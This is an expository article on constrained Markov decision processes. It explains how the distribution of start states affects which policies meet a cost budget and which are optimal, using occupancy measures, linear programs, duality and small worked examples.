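# How the start-state distribution determines feasibility and optimal policies in constrained Markov decision processes

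## Constrained decision problems and the distribution of start states

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of a decision-maker who acts step by step in an uncertain environment, collects rewards, and has to keep an expected cost within a budget. The cost can stand for energy, delay or the risk of a collision. The model comes from operations research and stochastic control. The basic reference, Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), covers a single controller with several objectives, such as low delays and high throughput. The model is now also common in safe reinforcement learning, where researchers train decision rules by trial and error under safety limits. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists a budget on expected cumulative cost among the field's most popular formulations.

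Both the reward and the cost in a CMDP are averages over the possible start states. Without a budget, one policy is best from every start state, so the start probabilities don't affect the choice of policy. Once there is a budget, however, changing these probabilities can change which policies are feasible and which of those is best.

### States, actions and policies

An unconstrained Markov decision process (MDP) has finite sets of states and actions. At each step the decision-maker observes the current state $s$, picks an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$. The next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The start distribution $\beta$ gives the probability $\beta(s)$ that an episode begins in state $s$.

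*Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (Dolgov and Durfee, 2006) illustrates this with a small example. A delivery company has one vehicle, which can be in good condition, worn or broken. Each year the company can deliver furniture, which hardly damages the vehicle, or appliances, which pay better but wear it out. A worn vehicle that carries appliances has a 10% chance of breaking down each year. The company can also service a worn vehicle or repair a broken one, at some loss of profit.

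A policy is a rule for picking actions. In general, it can use the whole history of the episode and can pick at random. A stationary policy uses only the current state, though it may still randomise: in state $s$ it picks action $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$. A deterministic stationary policy always picks the same action in the same state, which makes it the easiest kind to store and explain. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives a health-care example in which the states are patients' conditions and the actions are treatments. In that setting, a policy that picks treatments partly at random would be hard to defend to practitioners.

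To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards. The usual choice is the expected discounted sum, in which a reward received $t$ steps from now counts with weight $\gamma^t$, for a discount factor $\gamma$ that is at least 0 and less than 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 10. With $\gamma = 0$, only the first step counts. The value of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is then

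$$V_r^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big],$$

where the expectation runs over the random transitions and over any random choices in the policy itself.

### Costs and the budget

A CMDP adds a cost $c(s,a)$ for each action in each state. Putting $c$ in place of $r$ in the formula above gives the cost value $V_c^\pi(s)$, the expected total discounted cost of following $\pi$ from $s$. Write $V_r^\pi(\beta)$ and $V_c^\pi(\beta)$ for the same two quantities when the start state is itself random, with distribution $\beta$, and $d$ for the budget. The whole problem is then one optimisation over policies:

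$$\max_\pi\; V_r^\pi(\beta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^\pi(\beta)\le d .$$

A policy that satisfies the inequality is feasible, and the problem is feasible if at least one such policy exists. If there are several kinds of cost, each has its own inequality and budget, and a feasible policy must satisfy all the inequalities.

Some authors instead require an expected total utility to reach a threshold, as in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) and *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025). The two forms differ only in sign, because a utility $u$ whose expected total must be at least $\tau$ is a cost $-u$ whose expected total must be at most $-\tau$.

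The inequality limits only the expected cost from the start of the episode. A single episode's cost can far exceed $d$ if other episodes have lower costs. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) gives two cases where this constraint is too weak. A robot's collision risk may be acceptable on average from its starting position but unacceptable once the robot has reached a narrow passage near people. An online service may be within its allowance of expected failures when it starts up but later enter a congested state from which the expected number of failures is far too high.

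### Values as weighted averages over start states

For any fixed policy, the value under $\beta$ is a weighted average of the per-state values, and the cost is a weighted average of the per-state cost values:

$$V_r^\pi(\beta)=\sum_s \beta(s)\,V_r^\pi(s),\qquad V_c^\pi(\beta)=\sum_s \beta(s)\,V_c^\pi(s).$$

The derivation splits the expectation by the state in which the episode begins, which is $s$ with probability $\beta(s)$. Given that state, the rest of the episode depends on the policy and the transition probabilities but not on $\beta$. Both quantities are therefore linear in $\beta$, which only supplies the weights on the per-state values. Once a policy's per-state values are known, evaluating it under a new start distribution only requires recomputing the weighted sums.

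For the delivery company with $\gamma = 0.9$, Dolgov and Durfee report best values of about 95.3 when the vehicle starts in good condition, 94.7 when it starts worn and 86.7 when it starts broken. The average is about 92.2 if the three starts are equally likely, and 91.0 if the vehicle starts in good condition half the time and broken the other half.

The linearity holds for a fixed policy. If the policy changes with $\beta$, the per-state values change along with the weights, and the best achievable reward need not be linear in $\beta$.

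### Why one policy is best from every start when there is no budget

In the unconstrained problem, the choice of policy need not depend on $\beta$. We start with any deterministic stationary policy and compute its values $v(s)$. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards is worth $r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$, the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. If some action in $s$ is worth more than the one the policy picks, we switch to it.

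The switch raises the value from $s$. It also raises the value from every state that can lead to $s$ under the policy, and it leaves the value from all other states where it was. No start state loses. The switch is therefore an improvement (or at worst makes no difference) for every $\beta$, and nobody needs to know where episodes begin in order to make it. There are only finitely many deterministic stationary policies and the values never fall, so after finitely many switches no improvement remains. At that point the values satisfy the Bellman equation,

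$$v^*(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v^*(s')\Big]\quad\text{for every state } s,$$

which does not contain $\beta$. In the delivery problem the resulting policy is to deliver appliances with a vehicle in good condition, service a worn one and repair a broken one.

Grand-Clément proves that no policy can do better, even with memory and random choices. Suppose an arbitrary policy is followed for one step from $s$, and $v^*(s')$ is then received in place of all later rewards. The expected total is an average of the bracketed quantities in the Bellman equation, weighted by the probabilities with which the policy picks each action. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the total is at most $v^*(s)$ and randomising gains nothing here. Repeating the argument gives the same bound after any number of steps $H$. The substituted value then has weight $\gamma^H$, which tends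 to zero as $H$ grows, so the arbitrary policy's value from $s$ is also at most $v^*(s)$.

A policy is uniformly optimal if it is optimal from every start state. By the averaging formula, it is then optimal for every start distribution. A policy can be optimal for one particular $\beta$ without being uniformly optimal. If the delivery vehicle always starts in good condition, the best policy never lets it break, so changing that policy to leave a broken vehicle at the roadside forever would not affect its performance from that start. When $\beta$ gives every state positive probability, any policy optimal for $\beta$ is also uniformly optimal, because a shortfall from any state would lower the weighted average.

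According to Dolgov and Durfee, textbook definitions of an MDP leave out the start distribution because the best policy does not depend on it, a property called uniform optimality.

### Why a shared budget breaks the argument

Under a budget, one can no longer improve the action in one state without considering the others. An action with a higher reward may also have a higher cost. The budget applies to the average cost over all start states, so whether the policy stays within it also depends on the policy's cost from the other start states and on how often episodes begin in each.

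Suppose there are two possible start states, the budget for average cost per episode is 6, and a policy costs 2 from the first state. If three quarters of episodes begin in the first state, they contribute 1.5 to the average, and the policy can cost up to 18 from the second state without exceeding the budget. If only one quarter begin in the first state, the limit for the second falls to about 7.3. The second state's actions, rewards, costs and transitions are the same in both cases, but an action allowed there under the first set of start probabilities may exceed the budget under the other.

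Dolgov and Durfee show the same dependence on the start state under a different constraint, where the delivery company has to buy its equipment in advance. A truck costs 2, a forklift 3 and a mechanic's services 4, and the company has 8 to spend, so it cannot have all three. Delivering appliances requires the truck and the forklift, while repairs require the truck and the mechanic. If the vehicle starts in good condition, the best plan is to buy the truck and the forklift, deliver appliances and service the vehicle when it is worn. If the vehicle starts out broken, the best plan is to hire the mechanic instead of buying the forklift, repair the vehicle and then deliver furniture. A one-off purchase is not an expected cost, and in this version random choices do not help, as they can in a CMDP. But the best plan depends on the start state for the same reason in both settings, because a common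 limit means that the best actions in different states are no longer independent of one another.

For this reason, most work on CMDPs fixes a start state or a start distribution as part of the problem. Chang (2023), in *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality*, gives the same reason, that both the feasibility and the optimality of a policy might depend on the initial state. Once $\beta$ is fixed, policies with memory do no better than stationary ones. Szepesvári proves this by constructing, for any policy, a stationary policy with the same occupancy measure, which is the expected discounted number of times each action is taken in each state.

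### A two-state example

The smallest useful example has two states, L and R. The agent can stay or move to R when it is in L, but has only one action in R.

| State | Action | Reward | Cost | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | stay | 0 | 0.5 | L |
| L | move | 1 | 1 | R |
| R | stay | 1 | 0 | R |

Set $\gamma = 0$, so that only the first step counts, and let the budget be $d = 0.3$. With only two states a single number describes the start distribution, so let $\beta$ now stand for the probability of starting in L. A single number also describes a stationary policy: the probability $q$ of moving when in L. From L the expected reward is $q$ and the expected cost is $0.5(1-q)+q = 0.5+0.5q$. From R the reward is 1 and the cost is 0, whatever $q$ is. Weighting by the start probabilities gives

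$$V_r^q(\beta)=\beta q+(1-\beta),\qquad V_c^q(\beta)=\beta\,(0.5+0.5q).$$

For example, the policy with $q = 0.5$ has a cost of 0.75 from L and 0 from R, so its overall cost is 0.15 if a fifth of episodes start in L and 0.6 if four fifths do. Without the budget, $q = 1$ would be best from both states. The budget creates a conflict because increasing $q$ raises both reward and cost.

The example is adapted from one in Szepesvári's post, which has two rewards and no cost. The first, $r_0$, is the reward in the table. The second, $r_1$, is 0 for staying in L, −1 for moving and 1 for staying in R, and its expected total must be at least 0. Setting $c = (1-r_1)/2$ gives the costs in the table and turns the threshold of 0 into a budget of 0.5. Staying put always meets that budget, but it does not always meet the lower budget of 0.3 used here. The post describes policies by the probability of staying,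 which is $1-q$ in this section's notation. One endnote in the post mistakenly calls the policy of always moving optimal from each single start state, although by the post's own calculation this policy violates the constraint from L.

### Three separate questions

Three questions about a CMDP are easy to confuse, and a change in $\beta$ can affect the answer to each separately.

A constrained MDP is feasible if some policy meets the budget, regardless of the rewards. With a single budget, one can check feasibility by solving an ordinary MDP that minimizes expected cost and comparing the minimum with $d$.

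A policy meets the budget if the average of its cost values from each state, weighted by $\beta$, does not exceed the budget. If a policy violates the budget after $\beta$ changes, another policy may still meet it, so the violation does not show that the budget has become impossible to meet.

Whether a policy is optimal depends on its rewards and costs, and on how it compares with every other feasible policy. An optimal policy achieves $V^*(\beta)$, the highest expected reward possible within the budget under $\beta$. After $\beta$ changes, a policy can stay well within the budget but no longer be optimal. For example, the new start distribution may leave part of the budget unused, so that a policy with a higher expected cost would now achieve a higher expected reward.

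## How the start distribution enters the linear program

A policy's value is linear in the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state. It is not linear in the policy's action probabilities, because changing the action in one state also changes how often the agent visits the others. Using the expected counts as the unknowns turns a CMDP into a linear program, which maximises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. The start distribution appears in only one place in this program.

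### Counting visits

The occupancy measure holds these counts in discounted form. Let $p_t(s,a)$ be the probability, under a policy $\pi$ and a start distribution $\beta$, that the agent is in $s$ at step $t$ and takes $a$ there. Then

$$x(s,a)=p_0(s,a)+\gamma\,p_1(s,a)+\gamma^2\,p_2(s,a)+\dots$$

The probabilities for each step sum to 1, so all the entries together add up to $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$. Write $x(s)=\sum_a x(s,a)$ for the discounted number of visits to $s$. Each time the agent takes $a$ in $s$ it collects $r(s,a)$ and incurs $c(s,a)$, so

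$$V_r^\pi(\beta)=\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a),\qquad V_c^\pi(\beta)=\sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,x(s,a).$$

Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected reward and the same expected cost (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, 2008).

Conventions differ on whether to normalise the measure. Szepesvári, in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, multiplies it by $1-\gamma$ so that it sums to 1, and the start probabilities and the budget must then be multiplied by the same factor. The lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* define the measure with this factor but omit the factor from the linear program, which therefore solves for the unnormalised measure.

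The visits to each state obey a balance. The agent is in $s$ at step 0 with probability $\beta(s)$. To be there at any later step, it must have been in some state $s'$ one step earlier, taken some action $a'$, and landed in $s$, which happens with probability $P(s\mid s',a')$. The later visit carries one more factor of $\gamma$ than the step that led to it. Adding up over all steps gives the flow equation,

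$$x(s)=\beta(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a')\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

Visits to a state equal its start probability plus the discounted arrivals. The derivation does not depend on how the policy picks its actions, so the equation also holds for policies with memory.

In the two-state example, take $\gamma=0.5$ instead of 0 and let the agent move with probability $q=0.2$ whenever it is in L. The flow equations are

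$$x(L)=\beta+0.5\cdot 0.8\,x(L),\qquad x(R)=(1-\beta)+0.5\,\big[0.2\,x(L)+x(R)\big],$$

which give $x(L)=\beta/0.6$ and $x(R)=2-x(L)$. On average a visit to L costs $0.8\cdot 0.5+0.2\cdot 1=0.6$ and earns 0.2, while a visit to R costs nothing and earns 1.

| | $\beta=0.3$ | $\beta=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted visits to L | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Discounted visits to R | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Expected cost | 0.3 | 0.6 |
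| Expected reward | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The policy is the same in both columns. Doubling $\beta$ doubles the visits to L, which raises the cost from 0.3, exactly the budget, to 0.6. Changing $q$ would not help, because at $\gamma=0.5$ staying in L forever costs $0.5+0.25+\dots=1$, the same as moving once, so every policy has an expected cost of $\beta$. These two costs match by coincidence, and at $\gamma=0$ the expected cost does depend on $q$.

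Without a budget, $\beta$ changes the discounted visit counts but not the best policy. When the delivery company's vehicle is equally likely to start in any of the three conditions, Dolgov and Durfee report about 4.9 discounted visits to the good condition, 4.8 to the worn one and 0.3 to the broken one. If the vehicle always starts in good condition, the same policy gives about 5.3, 4.7 and 0.

### The linear program

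The CMDP is now a linear program in the unknowns $x(s,a)\ge 0$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{x\ge 0}\quad &\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad &\sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,x(s,a)\le d,\\
&\sum_a x(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a')=\beta(s)\quad\text{for every } s.
\end{aligned}$$

Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, traces the linear programming method to d'Epenoux's 1960 work on discounted problems. Much of the method's appeal was that a budget adds only one inequality. Kallenberg (1983), in *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems*, knew of no other technique for problems with such constraints. He also listed sensitivity analysis, the study of how a solution responds to changed data, among the method's advantages.

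The start distribution $\beta$ appears only on the right-hand side of the flow equations. The rewards are in the objective, the costs in the budget inequality, and the transition probabilities in the coefficients of the flow equations. Changing $\beta$ therefore changes the set of achievable occupancy measures but not the objective or the budget inequality.

In the two-state example with $\gamma=0$, the flow equations reduce to $x(L,\text{stay})+x(L,\text{move})=\beta$ and $x(R)=1-\beta$, and the budget inequality is $0.5\,x(L,\text{stay})+x(L,\text{move})\le 0.3$. The achievable measures form a line segment from "always stay" to "always move". At $\beta=0.2$ the costs along the segment run from 0.1 to 0.2, so the whole segment is within budget. At $\beta=0.4$ they run from 0.2 to 0.4, so only the half nearer "always stay" is within budget. The best point in that half has 0.2 for staying,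 0.2 for moving and 0.6 for R, with a reward of 0.8.

In larger problems the segment becomes a polytope, a bounded region with flat faces. Denardo and colleagues note that its corners are the occupancy measures of the deterministic stationary policies.

### Stationary policies suffice for one start distribution at a time

A solution of the linear program is a list of counts. To turn it into a policy, set

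$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{x(s,a)}{x(s)}\quad\text{wherever } x(s)>0,$$

and pick any actions in states with $x(s)=0$, which the agent never visits under this $\beta$. For the solution just found at $\beta=0.4$, the probability of moving in L is $0.2/0.4=0.5$.

We still have to show that this stationary policy really produces the counts $x$. Substituting $x(s',a')=\pi(a'\mid s')\,x(s')$ into the flow equation gives

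$$x(s)=\beta(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}x(s')\,P_\pi(s\mid s'),$$

where $P_\pi(s\mid s')$ is the probability of going from $s'$ to $s$ in one step under $\pi$. The policy's true visit counts, $y(s)$, satisfy the same equations. Subtracting one set from the other, the differences $z(s)=x(s)-y(s)$ satisfy $z(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}z(s')P_\pi(s\mid s')$. Now take absolute values and add up over $s$. The probabilities of leaving $s'$ for the various next states sum to 1, so

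$$\sum_s|z(s)|\le\gamma\sum_s|z(s)|.$$

Since $\gamma<1$, every $z(s)$ must be zero. The visit counts are therefore equal in every state, and multiplying by $\pi(a\mid s)$ shows that they are equal for every action too.

Every $x$ that satisfies the flow equations is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy. The occupancy measure of a policy with memory also satisfies them, so some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure and therefore the same expected reward and cost.

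Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, illustrate the construction with a single state in which one action continues the episode and the other ends it. Suppose a policy continues exactly twice and then stops, with $\gamma=0.5$. Its discounted counts are $1+0.5=1.5$ for continuing and 0.25 for stopping, so the stationary replacement continues with probability $1.5/1.75=6/7$. The original episodes all last three steps, but under the replacement one episode in seven stops immediately and some run for very long. The two policies have the same expected discounted totals, but the costs of single episodes can be distributed differently. Laroche and colleagues believed that nobody had formally proved the result for finite problems, though Szepesvári's post contains a proof from 2020. They extend the result to infinite state and action sets and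 to problems without discounting.

The replacement also depends on $\beta$. Suppose episodes begin in A or B, and B leads to A at the next step. In A the agent takes a risky or a safe action, and either one ends the episode. A policy with memory takes the risky action if the episode began in A and the safe one if it began in B. With $\gamma=0.5$ and half the episodes starting in A, the discounted counts are 0.5 for risky and 0.25 for safe, so the stationary replacement takes the risky action with probability 2/3. If only a fifth start in A, the counts are 0.2 and 0.4, and the replacement's probability is 1/3. Keeping the old replacement after this change would give a risky count of 0.4, twice that of the original policy. The theorem supplies a stationary policy that matches the original for one $\beta$ at a time, and that policy may not match it under another start distribution.

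Stationary policies also need little randomisation. A feasible linear program of this kind has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible set, where the number of positive entries is at most the number of constraints (not counting $x\ge 0$). The flow equations, one per state, account for one action in each state, and each budget allows one additional action. With a single budget, the policy therefore needs to randomise in at most one state.

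Alternatively, the agent can draw one deterministic policy at the start of the episode and follow it throughout. The probabilities for this draw usually differ from the action probabilities used at each step. With $\gamma=0.5$, moving from L with probability 0.2 at each step has the same occupancy measure as drawing "always stay" with probability 2/3 and "always move" with probability 1/3.

### The dual program

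Every linear program has a companion, its dual, which bounds the optimal value. To derive it, attach a multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ to the budget and a number $W(s)$, of either sign, to each flow equation. For any $x$ that satisfies the constraints, the unused budget is at least zero and the two sides of each flow equation are equal. Adding $\lambda$ times the unused budget, and $W(s)$ times the zero difference in each flow equation, therefore cannot lower the reward. After rearranging,

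$$\sum_{s,a} r\,x\;\le\;\lambda d+\sum_s\beta(s)W(s)+\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\Big[r(s,a)-\lambda c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)W(s')-W(s)\Big].$$

If no bracket is positive, the last sum is at most zero, and the first two terms form an upper bound on the reward of every feasible policy. The dual program looks for the lowest such bound:

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{\lambda\ge 0,\,W}\quad &\sum_s\beta(s)W(s)+\lambda d\\
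\text{subject to}\quad &W(s)\ge r(s,a)-\lambda c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)W(s')\quad\text{for every } s,a.
\end{aligned}$$

By the duality theorem of linear programming, the lowest bound equals $V^*(\beta)$ whenever the CMDP is feasible.

In the dual, $\beta$ appears only in the objective. A pair $(\lambda,W)$ that satisfies the constraints for one start distribution satisfies them for all others, though it may no longer be the best pair. Tercan and Ozay use this fact to bound the optimal reward after a change in $\beta$.

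For a fixed $\lambda$, the constraints are those of an ordinary MDP with reward $r-\lambda c$, and the smallest $W$ that satisfies them is its optimal value function, which does not depend on $\beta$. An MDP without a budget has no $\lambda$ to choose, which is consistent with it having a uniformly optimal policy. When there is a budget, the best $\lambda$ minimises the sum of $\lambda d$ and the $\beta$-weighted average of $W$, so it can change with $\beta$.

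For the two-state example with $\gamma=0$, the dual constraints are $W(L)\ge -0.5\lambda$, $W(L)\ge 1-\lambda$ and $W(R)\ge 1$. At $\beta=0.4$ the solution is $\lambda=2$, $W(L)=-1$ and $W(R)=1$, and the objective is $-0.4+0.6+0.6=0.8$, which matches the reward found earlier. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the reward gained per unit of extra budget, so raising $d$ from 0.3 to 0.35 raises the best reward from 0.8 to 0.9.

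Szepesvári warns that knowing $\lambda$ is not enough to find the policy. With $\lambda=2$, staying in L is worth $0-2\cdot 0.5=-1$ and moving is worth $1-2\cdot 1=-1$, so every $q$ is optimal for the combined reward. But always moving has cost 0.4, which exceeds the budget, and always staying has cost 0.2, which leaves a third of the budget unused. Only $q=0.5$ solves the constrained problem at this $\beta$.

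### Long-run average cost in unichain models

Discounting gives the most weight to early steps, where the start state matters most. Another common criterion is the average cost per step over an unlimited run. Under this criterion, the counts become long-run frequencies $f(s,a)$, the fraction of steps on which the agent takes $a$ in $s$.

Recurrent classes determine whether these frequencies depend on the start. A recurrent class is a set of states that the agent never leaves after entering and in which it keeps returning to every state. A model is unichain if every stationary policy has exactly one recurrent class and possibly some transient states, which the agent eventually leaves for good.

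To see what happens to $\beta$, multiply the flow equation by $1-\gamma$ and let $\gamma$ approach 1. The start term becomes $(1-\gamma)\beta(s)$ and vanishes, which leaves

$$\sum_a f(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,f(s',a'),\qquad \sum_{s,a}f(s,a)=1.$$

In a unichain model these equations determine the frequencies of each stationary policy, and $\beta$ does not appear in them. The linear program for the constrained problem combines these equations with the budget on average cost, so its feasibility and optimal policies are the same for every start distribution. Kallenberg credits Cyrus Derman's 1970 book with the proof that a stationary policy is optimal in this case.

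The two-state example becomes unichain if R leads back to L with probability 0.5 at each step. With $q=0.5$, the agent spends half its time in L in the long run and has an average cost of 0.375, wherever it starts. Under discounting, the start still matters. At $\gamma=0.5$, L receives 75% of the discounted visits if the agent starts there and 25% if it starts in R. These shares are 55% and 45% at $\gamma=0.9$, and 50.5% and 49.5% at $\gamma=0.99$.

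This independence is a drawback for safety because a cost that occurs only during a finite initial period does not affect the long-run average, so an average-cost budget cannot limit it.

### Several recurrent classes

The original two-state example is not unichain, because L and R are separate recurrent classes if the agent never moves. The average cost of never moving is $0.5\beta$.

In communicating models, where the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, the start can matter for a particular policy even though it does not affect the best achievable reward. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the budget on average cost is 0.5. Staying in A gives a reward of 1 at a cost of 1, staying in B gives no reward at no cost, and switching gives no reward at a cost of 1. An agent that stays wherever it starts has an average cost of 1 from A and 0 from B. An agent that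 first tosses a coin to choose a state, then goes there and stays, has an expected average reward and cost of 0.5 from either start. From A, a stationary policy can only come close to this reward, because it has to keep switching to stay within the budget.

*Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) contains a general version of this argument. In its communicating model, the constrained optimum is the same from every start, and a policy can achieve it by choosing a recurrent class at random once, at the first step. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, consider only stationary policies and allow models with states that are transient under every policy. The frequencies that stationary policies can achieve in these models may depend on the start and may form a nonconvex set that lacks some boundary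 points of the unichain polytope. Yu and colleagues prove that the best value still equals that of the linear program without a start term.

In a general multichain model, the agent may be unable to get from one class to another, so the start can affect the best achievable average as well. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) expresses a policy's expected average as the averages within its classes, weighted by the probabilities of ending up in each. These probabilities depend on where the agent starts. The linear program needs a second set of unknowns $y(s,a)\ge 0$, which track the flow from the start states to the recurrent classes, and $\beta$ returns to the right-hand side:

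$$\sum_a f(s,a)+\sum_a y(s,a)-\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,y(s',a')=\beta(s)\quad\text{for every } s.$$

Stationary policies may then no longer suffice, even for a fixed $\beta$. In an example of Kallenberg's, episodes start in states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/4, 3/16 and 9/16. From state 1 the agent can go to 2 or 3, in state 3 it can stay or go to 2, and it can never leave state 2. Only state 2 earns a reward, 1 per step, and the agent may spend at most half its time there on average. A stationary policy that leaves state 3 with positive probability will eventually leave it for certain, which puts all the time in state 2 and exceeds the limit. A feasible stationary policy must therefore never leave state 3, so its average reward is at most $1/4+3/16=7/16$. A policy that can depend on the time step can leave state 3 with probability 1/9 at the first step and never again, which adds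 1/16 and brings the average reward to 1/2.

The stationary policy computed from the linear program's solution can also earn less than the program's optimal value. If Kallenberg's limit is 1/4 instead of 1/2, the optimal value is 1/4 and one stationary policy earns it, but the computed policy earns only 3/16. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (2020) identifies the same mismatch between solution and policy as the main defect of this approach, since the resulting policy can miss the required frequencies.

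Altman, Tidball and colleagues (2000) proved that the optimal values and policies of the discounted problem converge to those of the average-cost problem as $\gamma$ approaches 1, even with several recurrent classes. The comparison requires multiplying costs by $1-\gamma$, since otherwise the total cost would grow without limit while the budget stayed fixed. The effect of $\beta$ on the best achievable reward thus disappears in the limit for unichain models but can persist in multichain ones.

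The start can matter even in a unichain model with a discount factor near 1. If the agent in the modified two-state example switches states with probability only 0.005 per step in either direction, then at $\gamma=0.99$ L accounts for about 75% of the discounted visits when the agent starts in L and 25% when it starts in R.

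## When a cost budget can be met, and when a policy breaks it

With discounted costs, whether any policy stays within the budget can depend on the start distribution. If there is only one cost, we can check this exactly from the start probabilities and the lowest cost achievable from each state, without using the rewards.

### The feasibility test for one cost

Let $m(s)$ be the minimum cost from $s$, meaning the lowest cost value that any policy can achieve from that state. Finding it is an ordinary MDP with reward $-c$, and a uniformly optimal policy for that MDP attains $m(s)$ from every state at once. Any other policy $\pi$ costs at least $m(s)$ from each state, which gives

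$$V_c^\pi(\beta)=\sum_s\beta(s)\,V_c^\pi(s)\;\ge\;\sum_s\beta(s)\,m(s),$$

with equality for the cost-minimising policy. The right-hand side is the lowest expected cost possible under $\beta$, so the CMDP is feasible if and only if

$$\sum_s\beta(s)\,m(s)\le d.$$

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) use the same inequality as their feasibility condition in *Beyond Hard Constraints*. Their method learns from recorded data instead of a known model, and it first estimates $m(s)$, ignoring rewards. Because these minimum costs are estimates, the test is only approximate.

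Since $m(s)$ does not depend on $\beta$, the test is linear in $\beta$, and the feasible start distributions are those on one side of a plane. With three states, for example, the start distributions form a triangle, and a straight line separates the feasible ones from the rest. Every start distribution is feasible if every $m(s)$ is below $d$, and none is if every $m(s)$ is above $d$. In both cases the line misses the triangle.

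In the two-state example with $\gamma=0$ and $d=0.3$, staying is the lowest-cost action in L, so $m(L)=0.5$ and $m(R)=0$. The lowest possible cost is therefore $\beta/2$, so the problem is feasible only when $\beta\le 0.6$. At $\beta=0.5$ the lowest cost is 0.25, which leaves 0.05 of the budget. Starting another tenth of the episodes in L instead of R would use up that remainder.

Tercan and Ozay point out that a fixed policy has its own plane, because its expected cost is also linear in $\beta$. In the example, the policy that moves with probability $q$ has expected cost $\beta(0.5+0.5q)$ and stays within the budget when $\beta \le 0.6/(1+q)$.

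| $\beta$ | Lowest possible cost | Cost of always moving | Values of $q$ within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.6 | only 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.8 | none |

### Several costs at once

With several costs, it must be possible to meet each budget on its own, but that is not enough, because the policy that minimises one cost may increase another. Suppose an episode starts at a fork with probability $\beta$ and otherwise in a state without costs, and only the first step incurs costs. At the fork, the left path incurs 1 unit of the first cost and the right path 1 unit of the second. Both budgets are 0.4. For any $\beta$, a policy can reduce either cost to zero by always taking the other path. But the two expected costs always add up to $\beta$, and the budgets add up to 0.8, so no policy can meet both budgets when $\beta$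 exceeds 0.8. When $\beta$ is exactly 0.8, a policy that takes each path with probability 1/2 meets both budgets, with an expected cost of 0.4 for each.

The same trick of adding up costs gives a general test. Give each cost $c_i$ a weight $w_i\ge 0$ and let $m_w(s)$ be the minimum cost from $s$ for the combined cost $\sum_i w_i c_i$. A policy within every budget $d_i$ has a combined cost of at most $\sum_i w_i d_i$, so feasibility requires

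$$\sum_s\beta(s)\,m_w(s)\le\sum_i w_i d_i\quad\text{for every choice of weights.}$$

These conditions are also sufficient. The cost vectors that some policy can achieve or improve on form a convex set. If the budget vector lies outside this set, a plane separates it from the set, and the plane's coefficients are weights for which the inequality fails.

Every choice of weights restricts $\beta$ to one side of a plane, so the feasible start distributions form a convex set. Tercan and Ozay derive this directly from the linear program. Suppose the occupancy measure $x_0$ satisfies all constraints under $\beta_0$, and $x_1$ satisfies them under $\beta_1$. Because the constraints are linear, the mixture $\theta x_0+(1-\theta)x_1$ satisfies them under $\theta\beta_0+(1-\theta)\beta_1$ for any $\theta$ between 0 and 1. So if a few start distributions are feasible, every mixture of them is too.

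When there are several costs, a mixture of infeasible start distributions can be feasible. Suppose starting in A always incurs 1 unit of the first cost and none of the second, starting in B always incurs the reverse, and both budgets are 0.6. Always starting in A or always starting in B is infeasible, but an even split incurs an expected 0.5 units of each cost and is feasible. This cannot happen with a single cost, because a plane separates the infeasible start distributions from the feasible ones, so any mixture of infeasible distributions stays on the infeasible side.

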